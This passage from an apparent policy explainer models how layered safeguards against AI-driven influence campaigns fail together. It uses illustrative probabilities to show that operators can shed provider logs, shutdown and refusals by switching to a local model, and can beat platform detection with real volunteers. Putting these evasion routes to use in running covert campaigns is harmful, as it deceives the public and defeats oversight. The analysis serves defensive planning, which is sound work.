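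The best evidence that the law can help against front organisations is a Tennessee company, allegedly funded by RT employees, that closed soon after the employees were charged. Logs helped to expose Dark Clark, but the provider would have found much less if the operators had written their internal reports themselves.

Bans are the only measure whose rating stays the same across the table, because a law can apply to whoever pays for a campaign, no matter how the work is divided. But investigators need evidence of the payment, and the search for it often starts with a log or a suspicious cluster of accounts.

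### Do layers of protection multiply?

Since no measure works everywhere, an obvious answer is to use all of them. Suppose each of the six has a 30% chance of stopping a campaign. If they fail independently, the share of campaigns that gets past all six is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 12%.

Six mediocre measures would together stop 88% of campaigns, but that figure depends on how many of them the operator can remove with one decision. An operator who runs a local model avoids the provider's scope limits and logs, and the provider can no longer shut the agent down. If the operator then recruits real volunteers, platform detection and identity checks lose most of their effect.

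| Arrangement | Layers left | Campaigns that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, fake accounts | 6 | 12% |
| Local model, fake accounts | 3 | 34% |
| Local model, real volunteers | 1 | 70% |

Even the 12% estimate is too low, because some of the six layers are steps in one process. A provider can't shut down a campaign it hasn't noticed, so logs and shutdown together give it only one chance to stop the campaign. If that chance is 30%, there are effectively five layers, and 17% of campaigns get through.

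Differences in operators' skill also make the layers fail together. Suppose half of all campaigns are run by careless operators and half by skilled ones, and each layer stops 50% of the careless campaigns but only 10% of the skilled ones. Each layer then stops 30% of campaigns on average. With six layers, 1.6% of the careless campaigns and 53% of the skilled ones get through, or about 27% overall. Nearly all the campaigns that get through are skilled, and a seventh layer of the same kind would mostly stop campaigns that the other six would have stopped anyway.

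These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the real probabilities, but they suggest how to choose the next layer. Another classifier on a provider's own service may be less valuable than a weaker measure that still works when the operator changes models, such as a check on who owns a think tank. It also helps to choose layers that strengthen each other, such as more expensive accounts and faster detection.

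In the Takaichi campaign, the failure of one safeguard didn't disable the others. ChatGPT's refusal didn't stop the operators, but the platforms could still remove their accounts, and OpenAI could still learn from the status report. The harbour contractor could get around all three safeguards by using a local model and real residents. It would then have to persuade those residents to take part and keep them from finding out who was paying for the app.
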